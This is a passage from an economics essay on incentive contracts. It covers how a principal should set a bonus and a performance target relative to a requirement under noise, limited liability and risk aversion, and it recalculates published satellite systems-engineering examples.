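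A cap on the bonus is one such consideration. At σ = 0.2, any cap between 0.055 and 0.059 rules out a target at or above the requirement, because the bonus would be too small given how seldom the agent would earn it. In *Optimal Incentive Contracts With Bonus Caps*, Chi and Olsen (2025) study contracts between two risk-neutral parties when bonuses are capped. They find that, under a condition on how the outcome reflects the agent's behaviour, the best contract pays the maximum bonus whenever the evidence of effort passes a threshold. With normally distributed noise, higher quality is always stronger evidence of effort, so this threshold is also a quality target.

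Fixed salaries can have a similar effect. *Balancing difficulty of performance targets* (Matějka and Ray, 2017) models a firm that has to offer a manager more pay. The firm can raise the salary or the bonus, or shift weight between performance measures. If it has reached the limits on all of these, it can raise expected pay only by making the target easier.

Risk aversion also breaks the tie, but which target it favors depends on who is risk-averse. An even slightly risk-averse agent prefers the small, frequent bonus, so the principal can hire it most cheaply with the low target. A principal that wants steady profits would set the target exactly at the requirement, because it then owes the bonus only when it has earned V. At σ = 0.2, the standard deviation of its profit is 0.34 with this target, compared with 0.36 at a target of 0.92. A department head who worries only about overspending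 a bonus budget would again prefer the low target, where the payment varies least.

### Why the target rises and then falls

The table shows how the target changes as noise grows if the principal pays the smallest bonus that works. It holds a = 1.2, r = 1, c = 0.05 and V = 1 fixed.

| Noise σ | Effort | Target T | Smallest bonus B | Project succeeds | Agent earns bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
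| 0.02 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 0.045 | 0.9998 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.049 | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.051 | 0.999 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.052 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.052 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.055 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.063 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

Up to a σ of about 0.06, the agent can work harder, and the principal raises the target to get it to do so. The target is highest when the agent reaches the limit of its effort.

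After that, the principal's margin stays at 0.2, the gap between what the agent can do and what the task needs. The agent's margin has to keep growing, because the agent will accept a bonus barely larger than the cost of the work only if it is fairly sure of earning it. At σ = 0.1 the agent needs a margin of 0.18, which is less than the principal's 0.2, so the target is slightly above the requirement. The agent needs 0.28 at σ = 0.2 and 0.36 at σ = 0.4. Expected quality cannot rise, so the target has to come down, and it falls below the requirement once σ exceeds about 0.12.

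After that, the target falls more slowly as noise increases, and it levels off near 0.8, two-thirds of the agent's capacity. A lower target would give an idle agent too good a chance of meeting it.

Safarkhani and colleagues report the same overall pattern for their satellite, with the best target above the requirement at small to moderate uncertainty and below it at large uncertainty. But the case for raising the target is stronger than the case for lowering it. When the agent has effort to spare, a principal who leaves the target at the requirement loses money, at least 2.5% of the project's value in the first example. When the agent is at its limit, the principal can leave the target at the requirement and pay a slightly larger bonus instead, with no loss on average.

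Under the low target, the principal also pays the bonus for some failed projects, which does not happen under the high one. At σ = 0.2 and a target of 0.92, it does so about 8% of the time. These payments are part of the 0.05 it would have spent anyway, but they may be hard to explain to whoever approves them.

### The shape of luck

With the bell curve, good and bad luck are equally likely. Jiang (2025), in *An Implementation Relaxation Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, gives an example in which luck can only help. The result equals effort plus a random amount that is never negative and averages 1. Effort costs half its square, and the agent could earn 1 elsewhere. With a target of 1 and a bonus of 1.5, the agent supplies an effort of exactly 1. It needs no margin above the target because this effort is certain to reach it.

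This contract gives the principal 0.5, the most that any contract could, while the best plan that pays a fixed share of the result gives it 0.464. The usual method of solving such problems misses this contract because it looks for the effort at which a little more would bring in exactly what it cost. Here the agent's payoff has a sharp corner at the target, where more effort goes from being well worth the cost to being wasted.

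The same kind of luck changes the best target for an all-or-nothing project. Suppose luck in the first example (a = 2, c = 20, V = 100 and σ = 0.1) can only add to quality, with small additions more likely than large ones. An agent that aims exactly at the requirement is then sure to meet it, so the best target is 1.00.

Now suppose that luck can only subtract, as when a schedule slips but never gains. Both sides want a margin again, and the principal wants more of one. The difference works out as

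T − r = σ·ln(V/B)

which puts the best target at 1.19. With the same standard deviation, then, the best target can be 1.00, 1.09 or 1.19 depending only on the shape of luck. A principal who has estimated σ and nothing else doesn't know enough to set the target precisely.

### The cost of effort

The linear cost matters less for the direction of the result. Whatever the shape of the agent's costs, a contract that produces the efficient effort, with capacity to spare, satisfies B·φ(z_A) = V·φ(z_P), because both sides equal the same marginal cost times σ/a. If the principal makes a profit, the contract also satisfies B·Φ(z_A) < V·Φ(z_P). Dividing the equality by the inequality shows that φ/Φ is larger at the agent's margin than at the principal's. Since φ/Φ falls as the margin widens, the agent's margin is narrower, so the target exceeds the requirement.

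With a cost of 20e² in place of 20e, the best target in the first example rises from 1.09 to 1.12, and the bonus falls from 13.2 to 8.6. *Towards a Theory of Systems Engineering Processes* (Safarkhani, Bilionis and Panchal, 2019) uses a quadratic cost of this kind in a set of numerical examples. The best targets in those examples rise with uncertainty and fall as the agent's costs rise, which fits the calculation for an agent with effort to spare. They are also higher for more complex tasks, in which each unit of effort achieves less. The calculation gives the opposite result, since cutting a from 2 to 1.5 lowers the best target slightly, from 1.12 to 1.10. Something else in the paper's examples must account for this difference.

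Rising costs add a possibility that linear costs rule out. *Balancing Incentive Weights and Difficulty of Performance Targets* (Matějka and Ray, 2014) shows that a firm can get the same effort from a risk-neutral manager with either of two targets, one below the manager's expected performance and one the same distance above it. The bell curve of performance is equally high at both targets, so a little more effort raises the chance of the bonus by the same amount. The manager earns the bonus less often with the high target and needs a higher salary to compensate. But if the firm cannot pay a salary below some minimum, and the manager has poor alternatives, the high target is cheaper because it leaves the manager less pay beyond what they would need to accept the job.

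In *Optimal Performance Targets*, Hu, Li and Ray (2021) set the target between these two, at the effort the firm wants. They find that with a risk-neutral manager, this target achieves the efficient effort, with a bonus that rises with risk. In the notation used here, the target equals expected quality and the agent has an even chance of the bonus. Expected quality is above the requirement in the first example, so setting the target there would also mean asking for more than the task needs.

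But the agent must also prefer working to doing nothing. With the quadratic cost and σ = 0.1, a target at the expected quality of 1.26 requires a bonus of only 3.2. The agent's expected bonus is then 1.6 and its effort costs 8.0, so the principal would have to add a fixed payment of 6.4. An agent that can shirk would take the fixed payment and do no work. The high target in Matějka and Ray's model has the same problem when noise is small.

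According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, Hu and colleagues find that firms prefer low targets because they get the same effort at lower cost. Matějka and Ray find the opposite for a firm with a salary floor. Attitudes to risk may explain the difference, since Hu and colleagues also study risk-averse managers, who value a rarely paid bonus at less than its average payout.

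### When a near miss still has value

The most important assumption is that the principal gains either V or nothing. Suppose instead that a result below the requirement is worth proportionately less, so that a quality of 0.9 is worth 90 and 0.5 is worth 50, while anything above 1 is still worth 100. In the first example, with linear costs and σ = 0.1, the principal then has much less reason to pay for a wide margin and wants an expected quality of 1.13 instead of 1.27. The agent still needs a margin of 0.18 above the target to accept a small bonus, so the best target is 0.95.

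This puts the target below the requirement even though the agent is using little more than half its capacity. The principal also has a real preference for this target, unlike when the agent is at its limit. With these numbers, the best target stays above the requirement only if the value falls to zero at a shortfall of about 0.37 or less. For the solar cells, that shortfall is 0.56 percentage points, so a cell would have to be worthless at about 19.9 percent efficiency for a mission that needs 20.5. A builder who could sell slightly weak cells to a less demanding customer should therefore set a lower target than one who would have to scrap them.

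### When pay cannot jump

The bonus is also all-or-nothing, and Poblete and Spulber (2011), in *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, explain why the parties might avoid such a bonus. An agent just short of the target has a strong reason to inflate the result, for example by borrowing money, and a principal about to owe a large bonus has a reason to spoil the result. Poblete and Spulber therefore consider only contracts under which neither party gains from a worse outcome, so pay can't rise faster than the result.

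If incentives do more good when luck is favourable, the best contract resembles a debt, where the agent hands over everything the project earns up to a fixed sum and keeps the rest. If they do more good when luck is poor, the agent keeps the gains up to a cap.

In their model, value varies smoothly with the outcome, but the rule has a stronger effect on the satellite builder, whose value is all-or-nothing. With a target of 1.09, the contractor earns the bonus at an efficiency of 20.63 percent, while the mission needs only 20.5. A cell at 20.6 percent is worth as much to the builder as one at 20.7 and saves it the bonus of 13.2, so the builder would gain if the better cell tested slightly worse. If the contractor could earn the bonus at an efficiency below 20.5 percent, the builder would rather receive a very poor cell than one that just earned the bonus but could not power the satellite.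 Only a target exactly at the requirement removes both temptations. A builder who wants to ask for more than the mission needs should therefore let someone else measure the cells.

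## A test case: requirements passed down in satellite design

Safarkhani and colleagues devised the satellite example for systems engineers, the people who make the parts of a large project work together. In their 2019 paper, they calculate how far a target should differ from the requirement and give the equations needed to check the results.

### Requirements or a score

In a large engineering project such as a satellite, the systems engineer divides the system into subsystems and gives each team requirements, which are figures it must reach. A US National Science Foundation project record gives the example of a car transmission that must cost less than $700 to make, last more than 200,000 miles and be over 99% efficient. Some engineers would rather combine cost, lifespan and efficiency into one score and ask the team for the highest score it can get. This approach is called value-driven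 design. Its best-known advocate, Paul Collopy, argues that requirements set the teams against each other and waste value.

The foundation sponsored a debate on the question in Fort Worth, Texas, in September 2010. By the end, almost everyone preferred scores, including most of those asked to argue for requirements. They thought a score guides design decisions more clearly, while requirements probably rule out the very best designs. The organisers were hardly neutral, since the award for the workshop went to the Value-Driven Design Institute. They also acknowledged that many details of how to divide a score among the teams on a large project were still missing. Cheung, Scanlan and colleagues, including a co-author from Rolls-Royce, applied the approach to aircraft engines in *Application of Value-Driven Design to Commercial Aero-Engine Systems*.

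Safarkhani and colleagues object that value-driven design works only if the teams want what the systems engineer wants. Teams inside one organisation may share the engineer's aims, but an outside contractor has its own profits to consider and will pursue a high score only if that is profitable. Vermillion and Malak (2020), in *An investigation on requirement and objective allocation strategies using a principal–agent model*, compared requirements with scores for an agent that bears the costs of design and knows things the principal does not. In their model, requirements can be worth more to the principal, but relaxing the model's assumptions can shift the advantage towards scores.

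The 2019 satellite paper takes requirements as given and looks for the best number to pass down. It can't settle the wider debate because it treats the satellite as having either full value or none, so a score could only show whether the satellite passed or failed.

### Two agents and twelve cases

The principal is the systems engineer. There are two agents, one responsible for electrical power and the other for propulsion. Both are risk-neutral, and each has its own contract with a fixed payment w, a bonus B and a target T, none of which can be negative. The satellite is worth V = 1 if both subsystems reach a quality of 1, and nothing otherwise. If the agents are identical, the principal expects

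Φ(z_P)² − 2·(w + B·Φ(z_A))

where z_P and z_A are again the principal's and the agent's safety margins. The square makes reliability more important, since two agents who each succeed 90% of the time produce a working satellite only 81% of the time. Each bonus depends on that agent's own result, so the power engineer can earn one even if the propulsion system fails.

Safarkhani and colleagues solve the model for an easy task (a = 2), where half of an agent's full effort brings expected quality up to the requirement, and a hard one (a = 1.5), where it takes two-thirds. Full effort costs each agent 1% or 5% of the satellite's value (c = 0.01 or 0.05), and the noise σ is 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2.

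These are round numbers chosen for illustration, but a principal could estimate the real ones from historical data. For propulsion, quality is measured by specific impulse, the thrust an engine gets from a given rate of propellant use, expressed in seconds. The best solid propellants delivered 252 seconds. Safarkhani and colleagues use NASA's spending between 1979 and 1988 to estimate a gain of 0.0133 seconds per million dollars, with a scatter of 0.12 seconds.

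Suppose a propulsion contractor could spend at most $90 million, which would add about 1.2 seconds on average. If the satellite needs 252.6 seconds, a gain of 0.6, the contractor's capacity is twice the required gain, so a = 2 and σ = 0.12/0.6 = 0.2. If it needs 252.8 seconds, a falls to 1.5 and σ to 0.15. A more ambitious requirement makes the task harder but makes luck less important relative to the required gain. If a task is both hard and very noisy, the cause is more likely to be a small budget than an ambitious requirement.

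The estimates of scatter might be too low for a single contractor, because they come from the progress of a whole industry or agency over several years. Safarkhani and colleagues also call the scatter a standard deviation, but their formula averages the squared errors without taking the square root. If the 0.15 points for solar cells were an average squared error, the standard deviation would be 0.39 points, and σ for a mission that needs 20.5 percent efficiency would be 0.26 instead of 0.1.

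### The published targets

The captions to the paper's results give the best contract for each of the twelve cases. The targets are as follows.

| Task | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, either cost | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Easy, low cost | 1.087 | 1.205 | 1.221 |
| Easy, high cost | 1.087 | 1.142 | 1.221 |

The mission needs solar cells with an efficiency of 20.5 percent. A target of 0.945 would mean an efficiency of about 20.4 percent, and a target of 1.221 would mean about 20.8 percent.

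Safarkhani and colleagues explain the high targets for easy tasks much as the previous section did. They say an agent with effort to spare works harder when the principal asks for more. On a hard task, they argue, the agent may well miss a high target, so the principal has to lower the target to attract the agent. The principal can still profit because the result may be better than the target. They say the targets rise from left to right because the principal is trying to keep the requirement within reach as uncertainty grows.

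They also say that the best target does not depend on the agent's cost. That holds in most of their cases, but for easy tasks at σ = 0.1 the best target is 1.205 at low cost and 1.142 at high cost.

A larger conflict, over the main finding, is between the paper's abstract and its results. In the abstract, the best target falls below the requirement when uncertainty is large, which is the pattern mentioned in the previous section. In the results, every target rises with uncertainty, and none crosses the requirement. The targets below 1 are all for hard tasks, and the lowest of them occurs with the least noise. Difficulty and uncertainty seem to be treated as the same thing in the abstract. In the paper's conclusion, the finding concerns difficulty alone, and Safarkhani and colleagues describe it that way again in a second paper, from 2019, on risk-averse agents.

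### What the authors leave out

Safarkhani and colleagues call their model a very crude approximation of reality. In the model, the systems engineer and the teams each make one decision, whereas real design goes back and forth between them. The result might change if quality did not rise linearly with effort, or if the random part of the outcome had a skewed distribution. The researchers don't claim that engineers are wrong to ask for more on hard tasks, and they suggest several reasons for doing so. The principal may underestimate the difficulty, or may set a high target to find out what is possible before settling on a final one. It may also suspect the agent of holding back a good design for a later job.

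An agent might accept an excessive target because it too underestimates the task, or because it expects to renegotiate later, especially with a principal that has given way before. Safarkhani's *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Agent Systems* later added part of the process that precedes the contract, in which a government invites bids and firms compete for the work.

Safarkhani and colleagues mention one more reason, that the fixed payment may be so generous that the agent doesn't care whether it can reach the target. They list this among the complications their model does not capture, but it follows from their own equations and affects every contract in their results.

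### Checking one contract

Take the hard task with high costs and little noise, where a = 1.5, c = 0.05 and σ = 0.05. The published contract has a fixed payment of 0.004, a bonus of 0.033 and a target of 0.945. An agent that works stops where

φ(z_A) = cσ/(aB) = 0.0505

which gives a margin of 2.03 standard deviations. Its expected quality is 0.945 + 0.102 = 1.047, and its effort is 0.70, at a cost of 0.0349. The bonus is worth 0.0323 on average, since the agent has a 98% chance of earning it. Together with the fixed payment, the agent comes out ahead by 0.0014.

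An agent that does nothing keeps the fixed payment of 0.004, nearly three times as much. If two agents did this, the principal would pay 0.008 and receive no satellite.

The problem comes from the size of the bonus. Apart from rounding, the bonus in all twelve contracts equals c/a, the cost of raising expected quality from 0 to 1. That leaves nothing to pay for a margin of safety. With this bonus, an agent prefers working to idling only if

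T ≤ Φ(z_A) − σ·z_A

where φ(z_A) = σ. (An idle agent's chance of a lucky bonus is too small to matter here.) The highest target that gets any work is then 0.88 at σ = 0.05, 0.79 at σ = 0.1 and 0.64 at σ = 0.2. All twelve published targets are higher, so both agents would idle in every case. Rounding doesn't rescue any of them.

The fixed payments hide the problem because they cover the agent's loss from working, but they give it no reason to work. Safarkhani and colleagues find that these payments increase with uncertainty. The agent needs more money because noise makes the bonus harder to earn. The paper explains the increase as compensation for a riskier task, but a risk-neutral agent needs no compensation for risk.

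Suppose the agents work anyway. In the hard, high-cost case, each meets the requirement with probability 0.82, so both do with probability 0.68. Expected pay is 0.073, which leaves the principal with about 0.61. The principal could do much better with no fixed payment, a bonus of 0.04 and a target of 1.06. Each agent's effort rises to 0.78, and the satellite works 99.9% of the time. Expected pay is 0.079, and the principal keeps about 0.92. Each agent now earns slightly more by working than by idling, which pays nothing.

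This also weakens the argument that a principal must lower the target to attract an agent. Paying both agents an extra 0.006 in total removes a 32% risk of losing the whole satellite. The lower target would make sense only if the principal could not raise the bonus, but Safarkhani and colleagues allow a bonus of up to 2c, which is 0.10 here.

### Why the computation went wrong

The most likely explanation is that the numerical search stopped too early. For each contract, the program uses Brent's method to find the agent's best effort. This method narrows a range of effort levels until it reaches a peak in the agent's payoff, and it can stop there without checking whether zero effort gives the agent a higher payoff. That check is essential here because the payoff dips before it peaks.

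A second routine, COBYLA, adjusts the contract in small steps to raise the principal's payoff. Routines of this kind can stop at a contract that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. Here the routine seems to have stopped before reaching even that point. With the same payments, raising the target from 0.945 to 0.98 would still leave a working agent with a small gain, and would raise the principal's payoff from 0.61 to 0.83. An early stop could also explain why the bonus never changes with uncertainty, which Safarkhani and colleagues call counter-intuitive. The bonus would stay the same if the search had started near c/a and barely moved.

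In their second paper, they note that the agent's payoff may have more than one peak, and they search more widely for the best contract. Although that paper includes tasks with the same a = 1.5, all its targets are above the requirement when effort is hidden. The comparison is only suggestive, because the paper assumes risk-averse agents and quadratic costs.

### The twelve cases recalculated

With two agents, one agent's extra effort matters only if the other succeeds. The principal therefore wants each agent to stop where

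φ(z_P)·Φ(z_P) = cσ/(aV)

Under the best contracts, each agent succeeds more than 99% of the time, so the extra factor Φ(z_P) hardly changes the answer. The method from the previous section then gives the target and the smallest bonus that makes the agent work.

| Task | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, low cost | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Hard, high cost | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
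| Easy, low cost | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.37 |
| Easy, high cost | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.28 |

All twelve targets are above the requirement. On hard tasks at σ = 0.2, the agents work at maximum effort, and 1.20 is the lowest of several targets that cost the principal the same.

The published targets for easy tasks are fairly close to these, especially when noise is low. Those contracts would work reasonably well if the principal moved the fixed payment into the bonus. The published targets for hard tasks are 0.11 to 0.23 too low.

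Noise does affect the bonus. In the hard, high-cost case, as σ rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the smallest bonus that works rises from 0.040 to 0.045 and then 0.053, and the principal's payoff falls from 0.92 to 0.91 and then 0.89.

Safarkhani and colleagues report the opposite for hard tasks, a payoff that grows with uncertainty. The gain comes from agents aiming higher when there is more noise, not, as they suggest, from noise giving the result a better chance of beating a low target. If agents worked under the published contracts in the high-cost case, they would already aim above the requirement, so noise alone would make failure more likely. But they would also widen their margin above the target, from 0.10 to 0.17 and then 0.23, as σ rises from 0.05 to 0.1 and then 0.2. The chance that the satellite works first rises from 68% to 78%, because the wider margin outweighs the extra noise, and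 then drops to 71%.

### Where the abstract is right

The pattern in the abstract occurs only on harder tasks than any in the paper. Once the agent is at its limit, the target that needs the smallest bonus is at least two-thirds of the agent's capacity, a. When a = 1.5, that minimum equals the requirement of 1, so the target never falls below the requirement, however noisy the task.

With a = 1.2, it does so once σ exceeds about 0.12, as in the previous section. Adding a second agent doesn't change that threshold, because once both agents are at full effort, the target depends only on a and σ. At that noise level, each agent succeeds 95% of the time and the satellite works 91% of the time, so with costs of 5% per agent, the project is still well worth doing.

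## Choosing the bonus and the target together

In the satellite cases, an idle agent had almost no chance of reaching the target, so the principal could hire each agent for little more than the cost of its effort. When luck matters more, an idle agent sometimes earns the bonus. The principal then has to pay the agent more than its effort costs, by an amount that depends on both the bonus and the target.

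### Rent from lucky success

The calculation is simplest if the agent can only work at full effort, at a cost of c, or idle. Let P_work and P_idle be its chances of reaching the target in the two cases. The agent works if

B·P_work − c ≥ B·P_idle

so the smallest bonus that motivates it is

B = c/(P_work − P_idle)

and the principal expects to pay B·P_work. After the cost of effort, the agent keeps B·P_idle, which is exactly what it could have expected from idling. Because of limited liability, the agent keeps this amount as rent.

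Suppose expected quality is 1 if the agent works and 0 if it idles, with σ = 1 and c = 0.1.

| Target T | P_work | P_idle | P_work/P_idle | Bonus B | Expected pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.841 | 0.500 | 1.7 | 0.29 | 0.247 | 0.147 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.159 | 3.2 | 0.29 | 0.147 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.159 | 0.023 | 7.0 | 0.74 | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 16.9 | 4.67 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
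| 4 | 0.001 | 0.00003 | 42.6 | 75.9 | 0.102 | 0.002 |

The effort is the same in every row, but the principal pays less than half as much on average at a target of 3 as at a target of 0.

Rent can also stop a worthwhile project. If the requirement is 1, work raises the chance of success from 16% to 50%. For a project worth 0.4, the work adds 0.137 to expected value, more than the 0.1 cost of effort. But with the target set at the requirement, the principal would have to pay 0.147 on average and would do better to leave the agent idle. With a target of 2, it would pay 0.117 on average, less than the value the work adds.

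### Two targets for one bonus

Targets of 0 and 1 require the same bonus because working raises the chance of meeting either one by 34 percentage points. The agent earns the bonus less often at the higher target, so expected pay is 40% lower.

Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Midterm Review*, start from a single-period model that includes this example. The smallest bonus that can motivate the agent is 0.261, and it works only at a target of 0.5, halfway between what an idle agent and a working one produce on average. Any larger bonus leaves the agent just willing to work at two targets, which Cetemen and colleagues call the easy and the difficult standard. They are equally far below and above 0.5, and the agent also works at any target between them. The difficult standard always costs the principal less. With a bonus of 0.74, for instance, the standards are −1 and 2, and the principal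 expects to pay 0.72 at −1 but only 0.117 at 2.

The easy target is harder to use when the agent can choose to do only part of the work. With a target of 0 and a bonus of 0.29, the agent would supply only 56% of full effort, because the last part of the work hardly changes its chance of success. Cetemen and colleagues show that the principal then has to raise the easy target, here to 0.44, while the difficult one stays the same. The smallest bonus that gets full effort is now 0.265, at a target of 0.67, which is two-thirds of the agent's capacity, as in the satellite model.

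So if the requirement is 1, a principal that can barely afford a bonus should set the target below 1, while one that wants to minimize its average payment should set the target well above 1.

### Rewarding evidence of effort

The rent can also be written as

c/(P_work/P_idle − 1)

The ratio P_work/P_idle measures how strongly a bonus-winning result indicates effort. If such a result is seven times as likely with effort as without, the agent's rent is one-sixth of the cost of effort. The principal should therefore reward outcomes that are much more likely when the agent works. With normally distributed luck, these are the highest outcomes, because the likelihood ratio (how many times as likely a result is with effort as without) rises with quality. In the example, the ratio is 1 at a quality of 0.5, about 4.5 at 2 and about 12 at 3.

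This is also why a single bonus does better than pay that rises in steps. Suppose the principal can pay at most 0.74, and offers half of that for a quality of at least 0 and all of it for at least 2. A working agent then expects 0.368 and an idle one 0.192. If the principal instead pays the full 0.74 for a quality of at least 1 and nothing below that, the working agent still expects 0.368, but the idle one expects only 0.117. The idle agent loses out because the single bonus moves pay from middling results to good ones, which an idle agent seldom gets.

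Cetemen and colleagues prove that the same replacement works for any scheme with a maximum payment, so the principal needs only a target and a bonus. This agrees with Kim's earlier result.

*The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) shows that when an agent either works or doesn't, and the number of possible outcomes is finite, the principal should pay only for the outcomes with the highest likelihood ratio. In one of the paper's examples, output is high with probability 2/3 if the agent works and 1/4 if it does not. A second signal helps to tell bad luck from idleness when output is low, but gives no information about effort when output is high. The principal has no use for this signal, because the agent already gets nothing when output is low and cannot get less.

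This is a reason for someone who delegates a task not to spend much on investigating clear failures. Chaigneau and colleagues find that when pay also has an upper limit, extra information is valuable only if it concerns results close to the target. The agent already receives the maximum for results far above the target and nothing for results far below it.

### The bonus as a statistical test

Deciding whether to pay the bonus is like testing whether the agent worked. P_idle is the test's false-positive rate, and P_work is its power, the chance of detecting real effort. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test with a given false-positive rate pays the bonus for outcomes whose likelihood ratio is above some cutoff. For a single measurement with normal noise, that cutoff is equivalent to a target for the measurement.

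The result is more useful when the principal has many measurements and no obvious target. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (Jeong, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who sees a series of noisy measurements and can make one of two payments. In one application, a health insurer pays a customer to exercise but can check only the customer's weekly weight. The best rule is to calculate how many times likelier the entire series is with high effort than with low effort, and to make the larger payment if that ratio is high enough.

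The best test depends on what the principal wants to minimize. *Delegated Classification* (2023) minimizes the maximum payment. Its contract pays a fixed bonus for every outcome that is more likely with effort than without. The bonus equals the cost of effort divided by the total-variation distance, which is the most that effort can change the probability of any set of outcomes. Here that distance is 0.383, which gives the bonus of 0.261 at a target of 0.5.

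The contracts that cost least on average are very poor tests by the usual standards of statistics. At a target of 3, an agent that works misses the bonus 98% of the time. This doesn't matter to the principal, who already expects the agent to work because the contract makes it worthwhile. The test only needs to make idling unattractive, which it does if an idle agent almost never passes.

### How high the target can go

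Nothing in the example so far limits how high the target can rise. At a target of 3, a working agent has a one in 44 chance of earning the bonus, which is 47 times the cost of effort. At a target of 4, the chance is one in 741 and the bonus is 759 times the cost of effort. As the target rises, expected pay keeps falling toward 0.1 without reaching it. *Moral Hazard in Teams With Limited Punishments and Multiple Outputs* (Quintero Jaramillo, 2004) finds that when quality has an upper limit, the cheapest incentive is an infinite bonus for the best possible result, which has a probability of zero.

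No employer offers such a contract, so something must limit the target. One reason is that the savings from raising it are small. Raising the target from 0 to 2 saves 0.13 and requires a bonus about two and a half times as large. Raising it from 2 to 4 saves only another 0.014 and makes the bonus about a hundred times larger.

The savings also depend on the far tail of the distribution of luck, the part the principal usually knows least about. Suppose luck follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the bell curve, with the same standard deviation of 1. For any target of 1 or more, a result above the target is about 4.1 times as likely with effort as without, so a higher target gives no better evidence of effort. Raising the target above 1 leaves expected pay at 0.132 but requires a larger bonus, so the principal should stop at 1.

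If the tails are fatter still, very high results are mostly luck, so they are weaker evidence of effort than moderately high ones. For salespeople, *A Theory of Sales Quotas with Limited Liability and Rent Sharing* (Oyer, 2000) shows that, under certain assumptions, the best pay plan is a bonus for meeting a quota. It applies when the salesperson earns a rent, for example because of skills specific to the job.

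Under Oyer's rule, if the hazard rate of sales rises and then falls, the firm should set the quota at the peak. The hazard rate is the probability density of sales at the quota divided by the chance of reaching it. The higher the density, the more a little extra work raises the chance of success, and the smaller the bonus needed to make that work worthwhile. Expected pay is the bonus multiplied by the chance of earning it, so it is lowest where the hazard rate is highest.

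For the bell curve, the hazard rate never stops rising. *Impact of Inventory on Quota-Bonus Contracts with Rent Sharing* (Dai and Jerath, 2016) explains that the firm then always wants a higher quota, and no best quota exists as long as the salesperson still earns a rent. The paper points out that stock can set a limit. A company that sells office furniture from a warehouse can't observe demand beyond its stock, so it should set the quota equal to its stock and pay the bonus if everything sells.

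If the firm also chooses how much to stock, the chance of earning the bonus equals the unit cost divided by the price. If desks cost 30 and sell for 100, for example, the salesperson would earn the bonus 30% of the time, far more often than in the contracts at the bottom of the table. The same should apply to any task where the measurement has a top mark, such as an inspection where the highest possible result is full compliance.

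### Limits on the bonus

Many employers can't pay a bonus many times the cost of the work. Cetemen and colleagues mention the public sector and nonprofit organisations, where pay varies little, and careers in which promotion is the main reward. If the bonus is capped, the principal should offer the largest one allowed and set the difficult target that goes with it.

The cap on the bonus doesn't have to be high to allow a large reduction in rent. In the example, a bonus of 0.5, five times the cost of effort, supports a target of 1.69, and expected pay is 0.123. A bonus of 1 supports a target of 2.21 and lowers expected pay to 0.114, which eliminates more than two-thirds of the rent at a target of 1.

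The project's own value may also cap the agent's pay. *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices* (Innes, 1990) models a principal whose liability is limited too, so the agent can receive no more than the project produces. The best contract in this model, which Chaigneau and colleagues call "live-or-die", gives the agent nothing if output is below a threshold and the entire output if it is above.

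For an all-or-nothing project with V = 1 and r = 1, this rule gives a bonus of 1 and a target of 2.21. It also rules out any target below the requirement, because a failed project produces no money to pay the bonus.

### Doubt about payment

A large bonus is worth little to an agent who doubts that the principal will pay it. In *The Tenuous Relationship between Effort and Performance Pay*, Kvaløy and Olsen (2012) consider contracts that no court will enforce. The principal feels bound to honour the promise only with some probability, and learns whether it feels bound after making the offer.

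If the probability of payment is the same for every bonus, the agent's doubt raises the bonus the principal has to promise but doesn't change the target. An agent that expects to be paid half the time needs to be promised twice as much, and a risk-neutral principal's average payment stays the same. But when the principal can also adjust effort, Kvaløy and Olsen find that weaker enforcement may lead to larger promised bonuses and less work. Someone who compared only the written contracts might conclude that incentive pay made people work less, when the actual cause was that they didn't trust the promise.

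An agent's doubt about being paid limits the target if that doubt grows with the bonus. This seems likely, since a principal gains more by breaking a larger promise. Suppose the agent puts the chance of receiving a promised bonus B at 1/(1 + B). A promise of 1 is then worth 0.5 to the agent, and a promise of 10 is worth 0.91. No promise is worth as much as 1, so the target has to stay below 2.21, as it would if the bonus were capped at 1. Quintero Jaramillo describes a similar limit in long relationships that rest on goodwill, where neither side will pay more than its future dealings with the other are worth.

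### The temptation to spoil the result

A live-or-die contract gives the principal a strong reason to keep the result just below the threshold. Innes therefore adds a monotonicity condition, which Poblete and Spulber also use, so that neither side gains from a worse result. With this condition, if the value of output rises steadily, the best contract is a debt with the principal as the lender.

Innes's condition may cost the principal very little. Suppose each unit of quality in the example is worth 1. Under the live-or-die contract, the agent receives the entire output if quality reaches 2.84, and expected pay is 0.107. Under the condition, the agent keeps whatever exceeds 1.83, and expected pay is 0.113, which is about what the principal would pay with a fixed bonus of 1.

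The condition is more expensive when the project is all-or-nothing because it forces the target to equal the requirement, as in the satellite example. At r = 1, expected pay is 0.147 with the condition and 0.114 without it, when the bonus is 1 and the target is 2.21. A principal who can show that it has no way to tamper with the measurement saves the difference of 0.033, which is a third of the cost of effort.

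### Agents who dislike long odds

All these calculations assume that the agent is risk-neutral and can't improve its chance of reaching a high target by taking more risk. A risk-averse agent would want extra pay for accepting a one in 44 chance of a bonus, but mild risk aversion need not rule out rare, large bonuses. *Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2018) studies a principal who chooses how long to monitor the agent, at a constant cost per unit of time. The principal stops when the evidence of effort is either good enough or bad enough. It pays a base wage in both cases and adds a fixed bonus if the evidence is good. If the agent is not too risk-averse, the principal can get as close as it likes to what it could earn if effort were visible, by offering a large bonus that the agent has a small chance of earning.

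### A review partway through

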